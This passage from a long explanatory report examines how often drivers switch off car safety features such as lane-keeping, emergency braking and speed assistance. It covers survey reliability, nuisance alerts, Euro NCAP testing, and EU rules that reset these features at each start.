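The percentages for Brake's single features are shares of drivers who said they had the feature, while AAMI's are shares of all drivers.

### What 54 drivers in 100 could mean

In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers whose cars have all five features in the Which? survey, 54 sometimes switch at least one off. Of those, 42 sometimes switch off lane-keeping and 12 switch off only other features.

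Suppose four of the 42 drive with lane-keeping off all the time, and the other 38 switch it off for one hour in ten, perhaps on narrow streets or through roadworks. The four drive 40 hours a month with it off, and the 38 drive another 38 hours. Lane-keeping is then off for 78 of the group's 1,000 hours and on for about 92% of driving time, although more than half the drivers sometimes switch something off.

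The same answers are also consistent with lane-keeping being on much less often. If the 38 occasional users switched it off for half their driving, it would be on for 77% of driving time. If all 42 who switch it off never drove with it on, the figure would be 58%. Even if every answer is accurate, the survey shows only that lane-keeping is on for at least 58% of driving time, assuming that people who switch it off drive no more than the others.

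Newer British cars are probably well above that minimum. Passingham explains that lane-keeping is on by default in most new cars in the UK and that settings may reset to their defaults when the car restarts, so some owners would have to switch it off again on every trip. Older cars may keep the setting.

### Why similar questions get different answers

The wording of the questions cannot fully explain why Brake's figure was 31% and the one Which? reported was 54%. Anyone who turns a feature off some of the time has switched it off, so Brake's question should have produced at least as many positive answers. Some drivers may have taken "have you switched off" to mean "is it off now". The format may also matter, because people tend to tick fewer boxes on a list than they would say yes to if asked about each item in turn. The phrase "at least some of the time" suggests that the Which? survey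 asked how often drivers turned off each feature.

Questions about "use" are even harder to interpret. IAM RoadSmart (2024), a British road safety charity, reported that a third of drivers never use six common aids, including collision warnings and cruise control. A driver has to engage cruise control, but a collision warning works in the background and may never sound, so someone with the warning on could truthfully say they have never used it. For the same reason, the mycar survey's finding that only 28% of drivers had used brake assist is weak evidence of how many had it on. The 29.7% in MdynamiX's survey who did not use lane-keeping may also include drivers who had it on.

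Many drivers also do not know which features their car has. In Brake's survey, 18% were unsure or did not know, and 12% of the German truck drivers could not say exactly which systems their vehicle had. YouGov's *Automated driving technologies UK drivers want in their cars* found that only 25% of UK car owners said they had automatic emergency braking. In the Dick Lovett poll, 60.5% of respondents said their car lacked an augmented-reality head-up display, which projects graphics onto the driver's view of the road. Up to 39.5% would then have one, which is hard to believe because these displays are found mainly in recent, expensive models.

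Such mistakes can raise the apparent off-rate even when every driver answers honestly. Suppose 50 out of 100 drivers have emergency braking but only 30 know it, and six of those 30 have switched it off. The off-rate in a survey would be 20% (6 of 30), but the true rate is 12% (6 of 50), because the 20 drivers who don't know they have the feature have left it on. This bias is probably common, since a driver whose car brakes unexpectedly is more likely both to learn that the feature exists and to switch it off.

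### Emergency braking in surveys and in cars

The surveys and observations appear to conflict most on automatic emergency braking. When IIHS inspected American cars in 2023, it was on in 93% of those where it stays off after a driver switches it off. The figure for front crash prevention as a whole was 96%, counting cars with either the collision warning or the automatic braking on. In the UK surveys, 34% of drivers said they turned emergency braking off at least some of the time, and 21.3% said they disabled it.

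The 34% could be consistent with the observations. If those drivers had the feature off for a fifth of their driving, it would still be on for about 93% of driving time overall. The 21.3% is harder to explain, since Carscoops describes these drivers as disabling the feature "outright". If they always drove without it, it would be on in only about 79% of equipped cars, lower than even the Ford F-150's 86% in the American study. Many of the British drivers would also have to switch the feature off again every time they started the car, because European rules require emergency braking to be on at each start, and Passingham notes that most UK cars use software designed for both markets.

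Brake's results give good reason to doubt such answers. The survey asked about the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights when the car brakes sharply. Brake points out that drivers cannot switch this feature off, yet 114 people said they had, more than the 87 who said they had switched off emergency braking. If at least 7.5% of respondents can be wrong about the stop signal, the same kind of mistake could account for much of the 5.7% reported for emergency braking. Drivers may, for example, have switched off a collision warning or the automatic braking that works when reversing, and called it emergency braking.

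Some of the difference may still be real. British drivers have a different mix of cars from those the observers checked, including some from brands new to the country. An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, told Passingham that these brands' systems may make more mistakes because they have had less training on local roads. Passingham also described test cars braking for crossroads that did not exist. Drivers whose cars do this may well switch the feature off more often than the owners of Mazdas and Volvos around Washington.

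Differences between countries cannot explain why three UK surveys within 18 months gave 34%, 21% and about 15%. Occasional switching off and confusion between features probably account for most of the gap between the surveys and the observations. We would need readings from British cars to know how much of the gap they leave unexplained.

### Asking drivers and checking their cars

The most direct way to measure the error in self-reports would be to ask drivers about their settings and then check their cars. None of the surveys above did this. IIHS surveyed some customers during its 2016 fieldwork at dealerships, but it measured the share of systems switched on by inspecting the cars. Fleet Auto News reports that QUT also studied 50 people using six driver assistance features, and that they said they were most likely to switch off lane-keeping. Hines notes that the drives took place in three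 vehicles, so they could not show whether people correctly describe the settings in their own cars.

A dealership would be a convenient place for such a study, because the driver and the car arrive together. A researcher could ask the driver whether each feature is on, and an observer could then check the settings menu. Comparing the answers with the settings would identify drivers who think a feature is on when a previous owner switched it off, and drivers who say they have switched off a feature that is on or that the car does not have. For cars with automatic resets, researchers would need a log of several weeks of trips to learn whether a driver who says they switch lane-keeping off "sometimes" does so once a month or every morning.

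## Why drivers switch features off

Drivers give different reasons for switching off different features. In the Which? survey reported in *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, most people who disabled speed assistance said they did not need it. Half of those who turned off lane-keeping said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting. Drivers who switched off blind-spot monitoring gave both kinds of reason.

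These answers are ambiguous. "Annoying" could describe an alert that comes too often, an alert that is wrong, or a tug at the steering wheel. A driver who claims not to need speed assistance may have stopped trusting it. Researchers learn more by comparing how often drivers keep different versions of the same feature switched on. Such comparisons give good evidence that frequent alerts, loud alerts, clumsy automatic steering and an easy off switch affect whether drivers keep a feature on. The evidence for the effects of errors, low trust and lack of need is weaker.

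### Frequent alerts and rare danger

In the General Motors cars that Flannagan and colleagues followed, the lane departure warning gave a median of 37.4 alerts per 100 miles when it was on. At that rate, someone driving 10,850 miles a year would get about 4,000 alerts, or roughly eleven a day. Even if one drift a month were dangerous, more than 99% of the alerts would be of no use.

Most of these alerts were technically correct. The car had crossed a line without a turn signal, but often because the driver was changing lanes on purpose or cutting a bend. A nuisance alert is one that is either wrong or correct but useless to the driver, and lane warnings produce many of the second kind. Cox and colleagues cite surveys in which drivers found audible lane warnings more annoying than collision warnings. They attribute this mainly to how often lane warnings sound, a problem made worse by drivers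 who neglect their turn signals. An alarm also implies urgency, which is irritating when nothing urgent is happening.

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alerts, because danger is so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has 10,000 moments a year when it might be about to leave its lane by mistake, and that one of them is dangerous. A detector that gives an alert in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of harmless ones will almost certainly catch the dangerous moment, but it will also give about 100 false alerts, so only about one in 101 alerts will be useful to the driver.

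In general, the share of alerts that are useful is

ds / (ds + (1 − d)f),

where d is the share of moments that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous moments that trigger an alert, and f is the share of harmless moments that do. In the example, d is 0.0001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so just under 1% of alerts are useful. Cutting f to 0.1% raises the figure to only 9%. For half the alerts to be useful, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless moment in 10,000. A carmaker can lower f by making the system wait until it is surer of the danger, but the driver then has less time to react and the system may miss some dangerous drifts.

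The formula explains why a feature can work as designed and still seem useless to its owner. It does not predict when a driver will switch the feature off. Eleven beeps a day clearly bother many people, but a hundred faint vibrations a year might not bother anyone.

A related problem with speed warnings is that a driver doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone often already knows it. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of American drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. In real cars, drivers who chose an audible alert also tended to allow themselves more leeway before it started. Of the 94 cars with an adjustable threshold and the sound switched on, 53% had the alert set to start at the speed limit, compared with about 70% of cars with only a visual warning.

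### Sound and vibration

Drivers tolerate frequent alerts better when the alerts are silent. In the 2016 dealership study by Reagan and colleagues, lane systems that warned by vibration were 16% more likely to be on than those that warned by sound. Flannagan and colleagues found that drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by nine to one. Those drivers had the lane warning on about twice as much as drivers of the Chevrolet Equinox, which could only beep.

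The nine-to-one preference is the more convincing of the General Motors results, because the same drivers had both options in the same car. The twofold difference is between Cadillac owners and Chevrolet owners, who may also differ in age, income and the roads they use.

The type of alert matters, but it cannot account for all the differences between makes. In 2023 the two makes that still warned mainly by sound, Hyundai and Kia, had the lowest on-rates for lane systems, which IIHS took as further evidence that drivers prefer vibration. After adjusting for mileage, the type of off switch and several other differences, Cox and colleagues estimated that Hyundais were 13% more likely than Kias to have the lane system on, and Hondas 10% more likely than Kias, with wide margins of error for both. Hondas had no advantage over Hyundais by this measure, even though they vibrate first and add a sound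 only if the drift continues.

### Steering that helps and steering that fights the driver

Cox and colleagues found that systems able to steer or brake the car back into its lane were 54% more likely to be on than systems that only warned. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 66%, but the result is less certain than that range suggests, because just 22 of the 2,384 cars had a warning-only system. Twelve were Mazdas, all with the system on, and ten were Hyundais, only one with it on. Since Mazda owners left nearly every lane system on, whatever its type, the 54% depends almost entirely on the ten Hyundais.

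The equivalent figure from 2016, 35%, is more reliable because that sample contained hundreds of cars of each type. Both studies found the same preference. Drivers might have it because a slight steering correction can deal with a drift silently, whereas a warning requires them to act. Some of the Fords, Mazdas and Volvos in the 2023 study let drivers turn off the warning but keep the steering correction on.

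How well a system steers also seems to affect whether drivers switch it off. *Why Drivers Deactivate Lane Departure Prevention Systems* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) describes an IIHS test of four cars at 50 mph on a four-lane highway. A driver made each car drift 40 times on curves and 40 times on straight stretches, and cameras recorded whether it crossed the lane marking by more than 35 centimetres. The Volvo S90 stayed within that limit in every trial, the Chevrolet Malibu in 80% of trials, and the Honda Accord and Ford Fusion in less than 20%. The Volvo and the Chevrolet also began to steer earlier, while further inside the lane, and turned less abruptly.

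Cox and colleagues report that the systems that intervened earlier and prevented more drifts in the track test also had higher on-rates among owners' cars in the 2016 observations. With only four makes, though, the two best performers would also have the two highest on-rates by chance one time in six. Volvo also differed from the others in ways the track test did not measure. A test with a dozen makes would be far more persuasive.

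Some engineers say nearly the opposite about early steering. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, told Passingham that making a car the safest to insure often conflicts with making it the most comfortable to drive, because a car that intervenes sooner can annoy its driver more. The track results suggest that the two goals can be reconciled, because a system that starts early can steer gently, while one that waits until the car is over the line has to pull harder. But the drivers in the IIHS tests drifted on purpose on a well-marked highway, so every correction was appropriate. On a narrow street, the same system may correct a driver who has good reason to cross the line.

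Passingham describes a 75-year-old owner of a Hyundai i20 whose car steered against her when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars. She called it "terrifying". Which? received hundreds of complaints after a request for experiences with lane-keeping in the MG4, an electric car, and some of them were about other models. People with complaints are the most likely to answer such a request, so the number does not measure how common the problem is. Still, these accounts show that drivers can experience a correction as a danger, which a quieter alert would not fix.

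Drivers also seem to value consistency. A 2019 study by Kidd and Reagan, cited by Cox and colleagues, found that drivers who agreed that a system consistently detected lane lines were more likely to say they would keep it on all the time. In a simulator study by Navarro and colleagues, drivers found a lane warning more agreeable when it gave fewer false alerts. Both studies recorded opinions, which are weaker evidence than the settings in owners' own cars.

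### A button or a menu

Drivers can turn off some lane systems with one press of a button, while others require several steps in a settings menu. Cox and colleagues found that systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on, with a confidence interval of 10% to 19%. Before adjustment, 93% of menu-controlled systems and 81% of button-controlled systems were on.

This comparison has a much larger sample than the one between steering and warning, since about half the cars had each type of control. But only Honda, Mazda and Volvo used both. Because almost every Mazda had its system on with either control, the adjusted result comes mainly from Hondas and Volvos. Menus were also more common in newer designs, which may steer better. The model adjusted for the age of the car but not for the quality of its steering, so better steering may account for some of the 15%.

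Putting the off switch in a menu probably has the most effect on drivers who are only mildly annoyed. Someone who hates the system will find the right screen, but someone irritated by a beep in roadworks may never look for it. If the setting carries over from one drive to the next, a single press in a moment of irritation can leave the feature off for years.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, discourages easy off switches. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) does not count a function as on by default if the driver can turn it off with a single brief push of a button. Such a rule can raise the on-rate without improving the feature, so a higher on-rate after a change of controls is not evidence that drivers like the feature more.

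### Wrong speed limits

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham Research drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for a little over 4,500 miles to test how often cars get the speed limit wrong. For European approval, a car must show the correct limit over at least 90% of a test distance of about 250 miles. Thatcham calculated the percentage of distance over which the display was correct, and also checked whether it was correct each time the limit changed.

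| Car | Correct over distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two figures can differ so much because most miles contain no change of limit. Suppose a 50-mile trip has 40 miles of motorway and 10 miles through towns, where the limit changes 20 times, once every half mile. If the car misreads five of the changes and corrects itself at the next sign each time, it shows the wrong limit for 2.5 miles. It is then right for 95% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes.

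The second figure is closer to what the driver notices. A driver learns nothing new from a display that correctly shows 70 mph for half an hour on the motorway, and is more likely to look at it on entering a village, or when a warning sounds just after a sign. *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* (Doyle, 2026) also describes changes of limit as the points where drivers are most likely to notice whether the system is working. A driver who passes 20 changes on the way to work would see about five errors a day in a car as accurate as the MG, and about two in a car as accurate as the BMW.

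Even so, accuracy at changes of limit measures annoyance only indirectly. A car that reads a 50 mph limit as 30 warns a driver who is obeying the law, while one that reads 30 as 50 stays silent, which is potentially dangerous but not annoying. The size of the error matters too. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually out by 10 mph when it was wrong, while the BMW was much further out. All three cars also sometimes showed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) adds that an implausible reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration if cruise control follows it. False warnings per hour of driving would be a better measure of annoyance.

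Al-Ani said that errors like these are "exactly why" people turn speed assistance off. That is an engineer's judgement, and the tests could not confirm it because Thatcham did not record whether MG owners switch the feature off more often than BMW owners. The Which? survey is partial evidence against it, since most drivers who disabled speed assistance said they did not need it. Some may have decided that after too many errors. Others may want to speed, and a more accurate system would more reliably give them warnings they do not want.

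### Trust, training and need

Errors may lead drivers to switch a feature off by lowering their trust in it. Cox and colleagues draw on a theory in which drivers' willingness to use a system depends on their trust in it and on whether it does the task the way they expect. Each experience with the system changes that willingness. On this account, a single alarming mistake could outweigh months of good performance. Which? suggests this sometimes happens, but neither source measures how often.

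*Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 studies for the British government. It found that drivers' trust varied with reliability and driving conditions, and that misplaced trust made them less attentive. The review covers systems that steer and control speed for long periods, so it bears only indirectly on warnings.

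Drivers seem to judge each safety feature separately. In the first Hondas that IIHS checked, lane departure warning was off in most cars, while forward collision warning was on in almost all of them. General distrust of safety technology explains little, because a distrustful driver would have switched off both.

By the same reasoning, lack of training can't fully explain why drivers switch features off. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) reports that 32% of the truck drivers in the German survey had received no briefing on their vehicle's systems, and 45% had relied on informal instruction from colleagues. It blames a "training vacuum" for the low acceptance. Yet 56% of drivers switched off lane-keeping, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. To explain that difference, poor training would have to affect lane-keeping far more than the other two. A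 more likely explanation is annoyance, since 53% of the drivers surveyed found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

In a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, described in Autocar's *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens*, 40% of respondents also said they had received too little information when they bought their car. A quarter were unhappy with their car's assistance features, but only one in ten were unhappy with the accuracy, so errors may not be the main complaint. Explaining the features might not raise the on-rate, however. Cox and colleagues found no reliable difference in on-rate between new and used cars, although they had expected new-car buyers to leave more systems on because, in an earlier survey, those buyers trusted the technology more and understood it better. One explanation they offer is that sellers are less likely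 to show used-car buyers how to change the settings, so those buyers may leave the systems on.

In a Thatcham survey, 39% of drivers believed that they did not need driver assistance but were pleased that others had it, according to What Car?'s *Majority of UK drivers feel safer with driver assistance systems, research finds*. But lane-keeping is most useful when a driver falls asleep or becomes ill, which even unusually careful drivers cannot easily predict.

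### Euro NCAP's road tests

Euro NCAP used to assess speed assistance on a route of only 100 km (62 miles). It rated the systems in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate", according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Buyers therefore could not tell from the old rating that one system might be wrong at a quarter of speed limit changes and the other at a tenth.

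In 2026 Euro NCAP changed its tests, partly in response to complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions (Euro NCAP, 2025). Test teams now drive each car for at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries. The 2026 protocol scores the speed display by both distance and event. An event can be a real change of limit or a change in the display, so a car also loses marks if its display changes for no reason.

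Euro NCAP's pass mark is modest. A car earns two points if it is right over more than 80% of the distance, and two more if it is right at more than 80% of events, with a 10% tolerance. All three of Thatcham's cars, including the MG, would earn full marks for accuracy if they did as well on Euro NCAP's route as they did in Britain. At least 60% of the driving must be on highways and no more than 10% in towns, which makes it easier to score well, especially on distance. The main benefit is that Euro NCAP can now compare cars using thousands of readings.

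Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) awards up to five points for "driver acceptance" of lane-keeping. Two of those points depend on how the steering behaves, including how much force the driver needs to override it. Engineers measure this on a test track at 70 km/h, with a robot controlling the steering wheel. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that lane-keeping tests on real roads are not planned to start until 2029.

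Cars can earn the other three points by adjusting their lane-keeping according to whether the driver is paying attention. This could reduce nuisance alerts far more than a better lane detector would. The driver in the earlier example got about 100 needless alerts a year and one useful one. Suppose that the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, that dangerous drifts happen only then, and that the car always detects the inattention. If it gives no alerts while the driver is attentive, the needless alerts fall from 100 to five a year, and one alert in six is useful instead of one in 101. Real monitoring systems make mistakes and give warnings of their own, so the actual gain would be smaller.

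Euro NCAP cannot remove the sound that accompanies speed warnings, because European rules require more than a visual warning. Its technical manager for driver assistance told What Car? that he does not think the audible warnings are beneficial. *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* (Baut, 2026) reports that Euro NCAP does plan to penalise cars that beep too much from 2029, but points out that it spent years giving cars points for these aids. In an interview quoted by Passingham, Euro NCAP's secretary general blamed carmakers for fitting poor systems "just to get the points".

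### Who is responsible

Road-safety bodies tend to stress the protection that drivers give up. ETSC describes vehicle safety systems as a critical layer of protection and says that widespread switching off undermines it. Euro NCAP's secretary general told Autocar of a "worrying trend" of media encouraging drivers to turn them off. The concern is reasonable because drivers notice every needless alert but never see the crash that a feature prevented, so the feature seems less useful to them than it is. Switching it off also increases the risk to passengers, cyclists and people in other cars.

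Testers and consumer groups put more of the blame on design. Thatcham wants regulators to test accuracy where speed limits change, and Which? says that lawmakers and standard-setters must make the features fit for purpose. The differences between makes support their view. Among cars serviced in the same region, the on-rate for lane systems ranged from 56% to 99% depending on the make. If carelessness were the main cause, the rate would not vary this much unless some makes attract far more careful drivers than others. The two camps' views are similar, since ETSC also quotes the president of the German Road Safety Council, who said that manufacturers share responsibility and that fewer false alarms would help.

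Drivers can also have good reason to switch off a bad warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lane warning prevents one serious crash a year for every 100,000 drivers who keep it on, and that each driver gets 4,000 alerts a year. That is 400 million alerts for every serious crash prevented. A driver might sensibly decide that the distraction outweighs the protection, particularly if the system also steers at the wrong moment. Euro NCAP's technical director told Passingham that some lane systems had been too aggressive and had created additional risks. The argument is much weaker for emergency braking, which seldom intervenes and prevents far more crashes, unless the car often brakes for no reason.

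A randomised trial could help to show how much switching off is due to poor design and how much to drivers' attitudes to risk. A carmaker could give identical cars different versions of the lane-keeping software, such as one that beeps and one that steers early and gently, then record the settings and dangerous drifts for a year. If nearly everyone kept the better version on, poor design would explain most of the switching off. If many drivers still turned off an accurate and quiet system, their attitudes to risk would deserve more attention. The trial would also need a group with the feature disabled from the start, to test whether switching off a bad version is reasonable. If that group had no more dangerous drifts or crashes than the group with the bad version, drivers who switched it off would have given up no safety benefit.

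MG has released a software update for the MG4 since Which? collected its complaints. If the company recorded how often owners switched lane-keeping off before and after the update, it could cheaply test whether the same drivers, in the same cars, kept a better system on.

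## Factory settings and features that switch themselves back on

How long a feature stays off depends on how the car stores the driver's choice, as well as on how annoying the feature is. A driver who dislikes a feature has to switch it off only once if the car keeps the setting until someone changes it, but has to do so on every trip if the feature automatically turns back on at each start.

Resets can also make inspections overstate how much a feature is used. Suppose 100 drivers each make a 20-minute trip, and 40 of them switch speed assistance off after one minute. An observer who later starts the cars in a workshop will find it on in all 100, although it was on for only 62% of driving time. If the setting carried over between trips and the same 40 drivers left the feature off, the observer would find it on in 60% of the cars, which would match its share of driving time.

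For trips of equal length, the share of driving time with a reset feature on is

1 − p(1 − e),

where p is the share of trips on which the driver switches it off, and e is the average fraction of those trips that has passed by then. In the example p is 0.4 and e is 0.05. A reading taken just after a start reveals neither number.

If a feature switches itself back on at the start of every trip, an "off" reading in a log or crash recorder is more informative, because somebody must have switched it off on that trip.

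### What European law requires

The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144 requires all new motor vehicles to have speed assistance, drowsiness and distraction warnings, reversing detection, an emergency stop signal, an event data recorder and a standard interface for fitting an alcohol interlock. Cars and vans must also have automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping. The speed assistance requirement applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles sold from July 2024, according to *ISA in the USA?*, a survey of American drivers (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024).

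| Feature | On again at each start | What the driver can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance | Yes | All of it, or only the warning or speed control |
| Emergency lane-keeping | Yes | All of it, if the carmaker provides a switch, with at least two deliberate actions |
| Automatic emergency braking | Yes | The system, separately from lane-keeping, by a sequence of actions |
| Drowsiness warning | Yes, though the carmaker may add a condition | The warnings |
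| Event data recorder | Always on | Nothing |

The law requires carmakers to let drivers switch speed assistance off, but it doesn't require an off switch for lane-keeping. A recital in the regulation, reproduced by the legislation database Lexaris, cites false warnings, bad weather and conflicting road markings as reasons for a driver to switch speed assistance off.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets no minimum number of actions for switching speed assistance off, so a single press can be enough. Switching it back on must not take more actions than switching it off. A carmaker may offer a button that silences one warning, or a setting that keeps the visual warning but removes the sound or vibration. The system must return to normal operation each time the car starts, although the carmaker may make this happen only if the driver's door has been opened. In that case,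 a driver who turns the engine off at a level crossing and stays in the car might keep the earlier setting.

Some cars always show the speed limit and chime when it changes. The regulation lets drivers permanently disable that chime, but not the warning for exceeding the limit.

The European Commission counts pressing and holding a button as two deliberate actions for switching off lane-keeping, so the off switch need not be deep in a menu. A constant visual signal must then show the driver that the system is off. For drowsiness warnings, an annex published by the Austrian Parliament lets carmakers tie the reset to the door being opened or to how long the vehicle has been off, up to 15 minutes.

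These rules cover emergency lane-keeping, but many cars also have a version that steers in less urgent situations. Passingham notes that the law does not require this second function, but that a car loses Euro NCAP points if it lacks it or leaves it off by default. In many cars, switching it off also switches off the emergency function. A driver annoyed by routine steering corrections may therefore give up the rarer intervention that could prevent a serious crash.

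### Great Britain and the United States

The European rules apply in Northern Ireland but not automatically in Great Britain, where many new cars reset anyway because they use the same software. In *Motor Vehicles*, a written answer to Parliament from May 2026, the minister Lightwood (2026) said the government had consulted on making emergency lane-keeping and other technologies compulsory in Great Britain. The consultation had closed, but the government does not appear to have announced a decision by late 2026.

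When Cox and colleagues published their study in October 2024, American carmakers could choose whether these systems reset. Most kept the driver's lane-system settings from one drive to the next, and speed warnings were optional equipment. The researchers suggested that manufacturers copy the European reset for speed warnings. There is no sign that a federal rule has since required resets for lane or speed systems.

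### What happens when the factory setting is off

A factory setting is the one a car has when it reaches its first owner. For some features, that setting lasts until the owner changes it, which may never happen. Others return to the factory setting every time the car starts, even if the owner has changed it.

The best evidence on factory settings comes from speed warnings in the cars that IIHS observed at dealerships. According to the owner's manual for the 2017 Mazda CX-5, the car comes with the speed limit display on and the warning off. Cox and colleagues found the display on in 77% of Mazdas, the visual warning in 22% and the audible warning in 2%. If all the Mazdas had the same factory settings, the display was still at its factory setting in roughly three-quarters of them, and so was the visual warning.

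Honda's manuals show that the visual speed warning was on by default in three of the five combinations of model and model year they covered that had a speed warning. The warning was on in a much higher share of Hondas than Mazdas, and Cox and colleagues think the factory setting probably contributed.

A dislike of driver assistance among Mazda owners cannot easily explain the low Mazda figure, since 99% of the Mazdas had a lane system on. But the comparison with Honda does not prove that the factory setting caused the difference. The researchers inferred the factory settings of every Mazda from one manual, and a dealer could have changed them before handing over the car. The two makes also differ in their displays, menus and customers. Honda's warning is only visual, so owners who leave it on don't have to put up with a sound.

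Comparing the three Hondas that came with the warning turned on to the other two Hondas would at least rule out differences between makes. A carmaker could run a better test by randomly varying the factory setting among otherwise identical cars and recording how many owners changed it.

The warning threshold raises a similar problem. In the Mazdas and Hondas whose factory settings are known, the warning starts at the speed limit. This may help explain why most drivers with only a visual warning had it set to start there, but some may have preferred that setting.

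A feature that is on when the car leaves the factory does not always stay on. Many Chevrolet Equinox owners, for example, switched off their lane warning. Features that are off by default may be more likely to keep their setting, because owners have little reason to open the menu for a silent feature, whereas one that is on can irritate them several times a day.

### How often drivers switch speed assistance off

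No carmaker, fleet operator or research group appears to have published the share of trips on which drivers switch speed assistance off since it became compulsory on all new EU cars. Carmakers must collect closely related data, however. Under the European Commission's regulation, they have to give the authorities that approve their vehicles three kinds of information:

- the shares of driving time or distance with speed assistance on and off, separately for sound warnings, vibrating warnings, pedal feedback and speed control
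- the shares with drivers observing the speed limit that the system detected and overriding it
- the average time between the system coming on and the driver switching it off.

The authorities had to combine these data and send them to the Commission on 7 July 2024, then at least every six months for two years. The Commission should therefore have received about five sets of data by July 2026, but it does not appear to have published any of them.

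These data could be combined with the average trip length to estimate how often drivers switch the system off. If speed assistance was off for 38% of driving time, and drivers who switched it off did so one minute into a 20-minute trip, the earlier formula gives 0.38 / 0.95, or 40% of trips. This estimate could not show whether 40% of drivers switched it off on every trip or all drivers switched it off on 40% of their trips. Drivers who switched it off on every trip would almost never have its protection, while those who did so on only some trips might use it wherever it worked well.

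The European Union's regulation requires the Commission to report on the new safety features by 7 July 2027. The report must cover their penetration rates, their convenience for users, and the accuracy of speed assistance in real driving. The regulation does not explicitly require data on how often drivers leave the features on, so a report could give a deployment count, omit that data, and still meet the requirements.

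Crash recorders are another possible source of data. European law requires them to record the state of all the car's safety systems around a collision, and drivers cannot switch the recorders off. National authorities can use the anonymised data for crash research, so they could repeat the American study of crashed Hondas with cars of many makes.

The evidence from before the requirement is limited. In spring 2022, Day, Norman and colleagues interviewed 20 British drivers whose cars could limit their speed (*The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*, 2023). Six always drove with the system on, 11 used it on particular journeys and three never used it. These proportions are weak evidence about drivers in general, because the researchers had screened 750 people on an online platform to find 20 users and 20 similar non-users. The cars dated from 2016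 to 2021, and not all such systems came on by default.

Day and colleagues also cite a field trial by Lai and Carsten in which drivers could override a speed limiter. Drivers did so 16% of the time on roads with a 70 mph limit, 13% on roads with a 20 mph limit and between 2% and 8% elsewhere. The limiter takes over again once the driver no longer wants to exceed the limit, so these figures don't measure how often drivers switch the system off. They do suggest that switch-off rates should be reported separately for each type of road.

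### Whether resets keep features on

The case for resets is strongest when nobody meant a feature to stay off, such as when a driver impatiently switched it off in roadworks or a used car was sold with it off. Lightwood defended the reset on these grounds, saying that it stops drivers from having systems permanently off, whether deliberately or by accident. Drivers can still switch the feature off on each trip.

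For a single feature, a reset also seems to have little downside. Even if a driver switches the feature off at every start, it is on for a few seconds longer than if it had stayed off. If the driver forgets on one trip in ten, it is on for that whole trip. The potential gains are large. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that speed-limiting assistance could reduce serious road injuries by up to 29% if every car used it, but by only 12% if drivers chose when to use it.

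There is little direct evidence that resets make people drive longer with a feature on. Cox and colleagues compared two designs in Mazdas. The lasting setting for the lane system was off in 1% of the 452 cars where a button changed that setting, and in none of the 254 where the button affected only the current trip. Almost every owner left the system on with either design, so a reset could have increased use only slightly.

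To find out what American drivers would accept, Reagan and Cicchino randomly assigned 1,802 of them to read about a speed warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a limiter that stops the car from accelerating further. Each description said that the driver could switch the system off but that it would be on again the next time the car started.

| Version | Acceptable overall | Acceptable if on at every start | Would keep it on |
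|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 63.8% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Pedal that pushes back | 50.0% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| Speed limiter | 51.5% | 48.3% | 44.8% |

In all three groups, about as many people accepted a system that came on at every start as accepted the system overall. This suggests that people object mainly to the feature, not to the reset. The evidence is weak because everyone had already read about the reset, so no group judged the same system with a setting that persisted between starts. Respondents were also predicting their reaction to something most had probably never used.

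Such predictions may be unreliable. In *ISA Interface Study*, Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) had 30 British drivers try five versions of speed assistance in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers found speed control without a vibrating pedal acceptable, while the researchers concluded that sound warnings and a vibrating pedal alone were poor choices. The American respondents had preferred warnings to a limiter. Nationality may explain the difference, but an intermittent beep may also seem more tolerable in a description than while driving.

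The main problem with resetting an irritating feature is that drivers may switch it off again. In the simulator, both the sound warning and the vibrating pedal significantly reduced average speed on 30 mph roads, but participants could not switch them off. Carsten and colleagues expected annoyed drivers to do so in a real car, which would remove much of the benefit. European law allows carmakers to meet the requirement with a sound warning, which the reset turns back on at every start.

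Repeatedly switching a feature off could also become a habit. A driver who objects to false warnings in towns may learn to press the button before every trip, including long motorway journeys on which the system would work well. Nobody appears to have tracked whether this habit develops, or whether drivers stop bothering after a few weeks. Shortcut buttons would make switching off easier. Mazda's temporary button switches off several assistance features with one press, so a driver irritated by one can lose the others too. In Europe, a single press could switch off speed assistance but not emergency lane-keeping.

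The European reset also undoes a setting that many American drivers seem to like, a visual speed warning without the sound. At the dealerships, far more cars had the visual warning on than the audible one. European drivers can choose the visual warning alone, but they have to do it again on every trip. If silencing the sound takes as much effort as switching off the whole system, some drivers will probably switch off everything.

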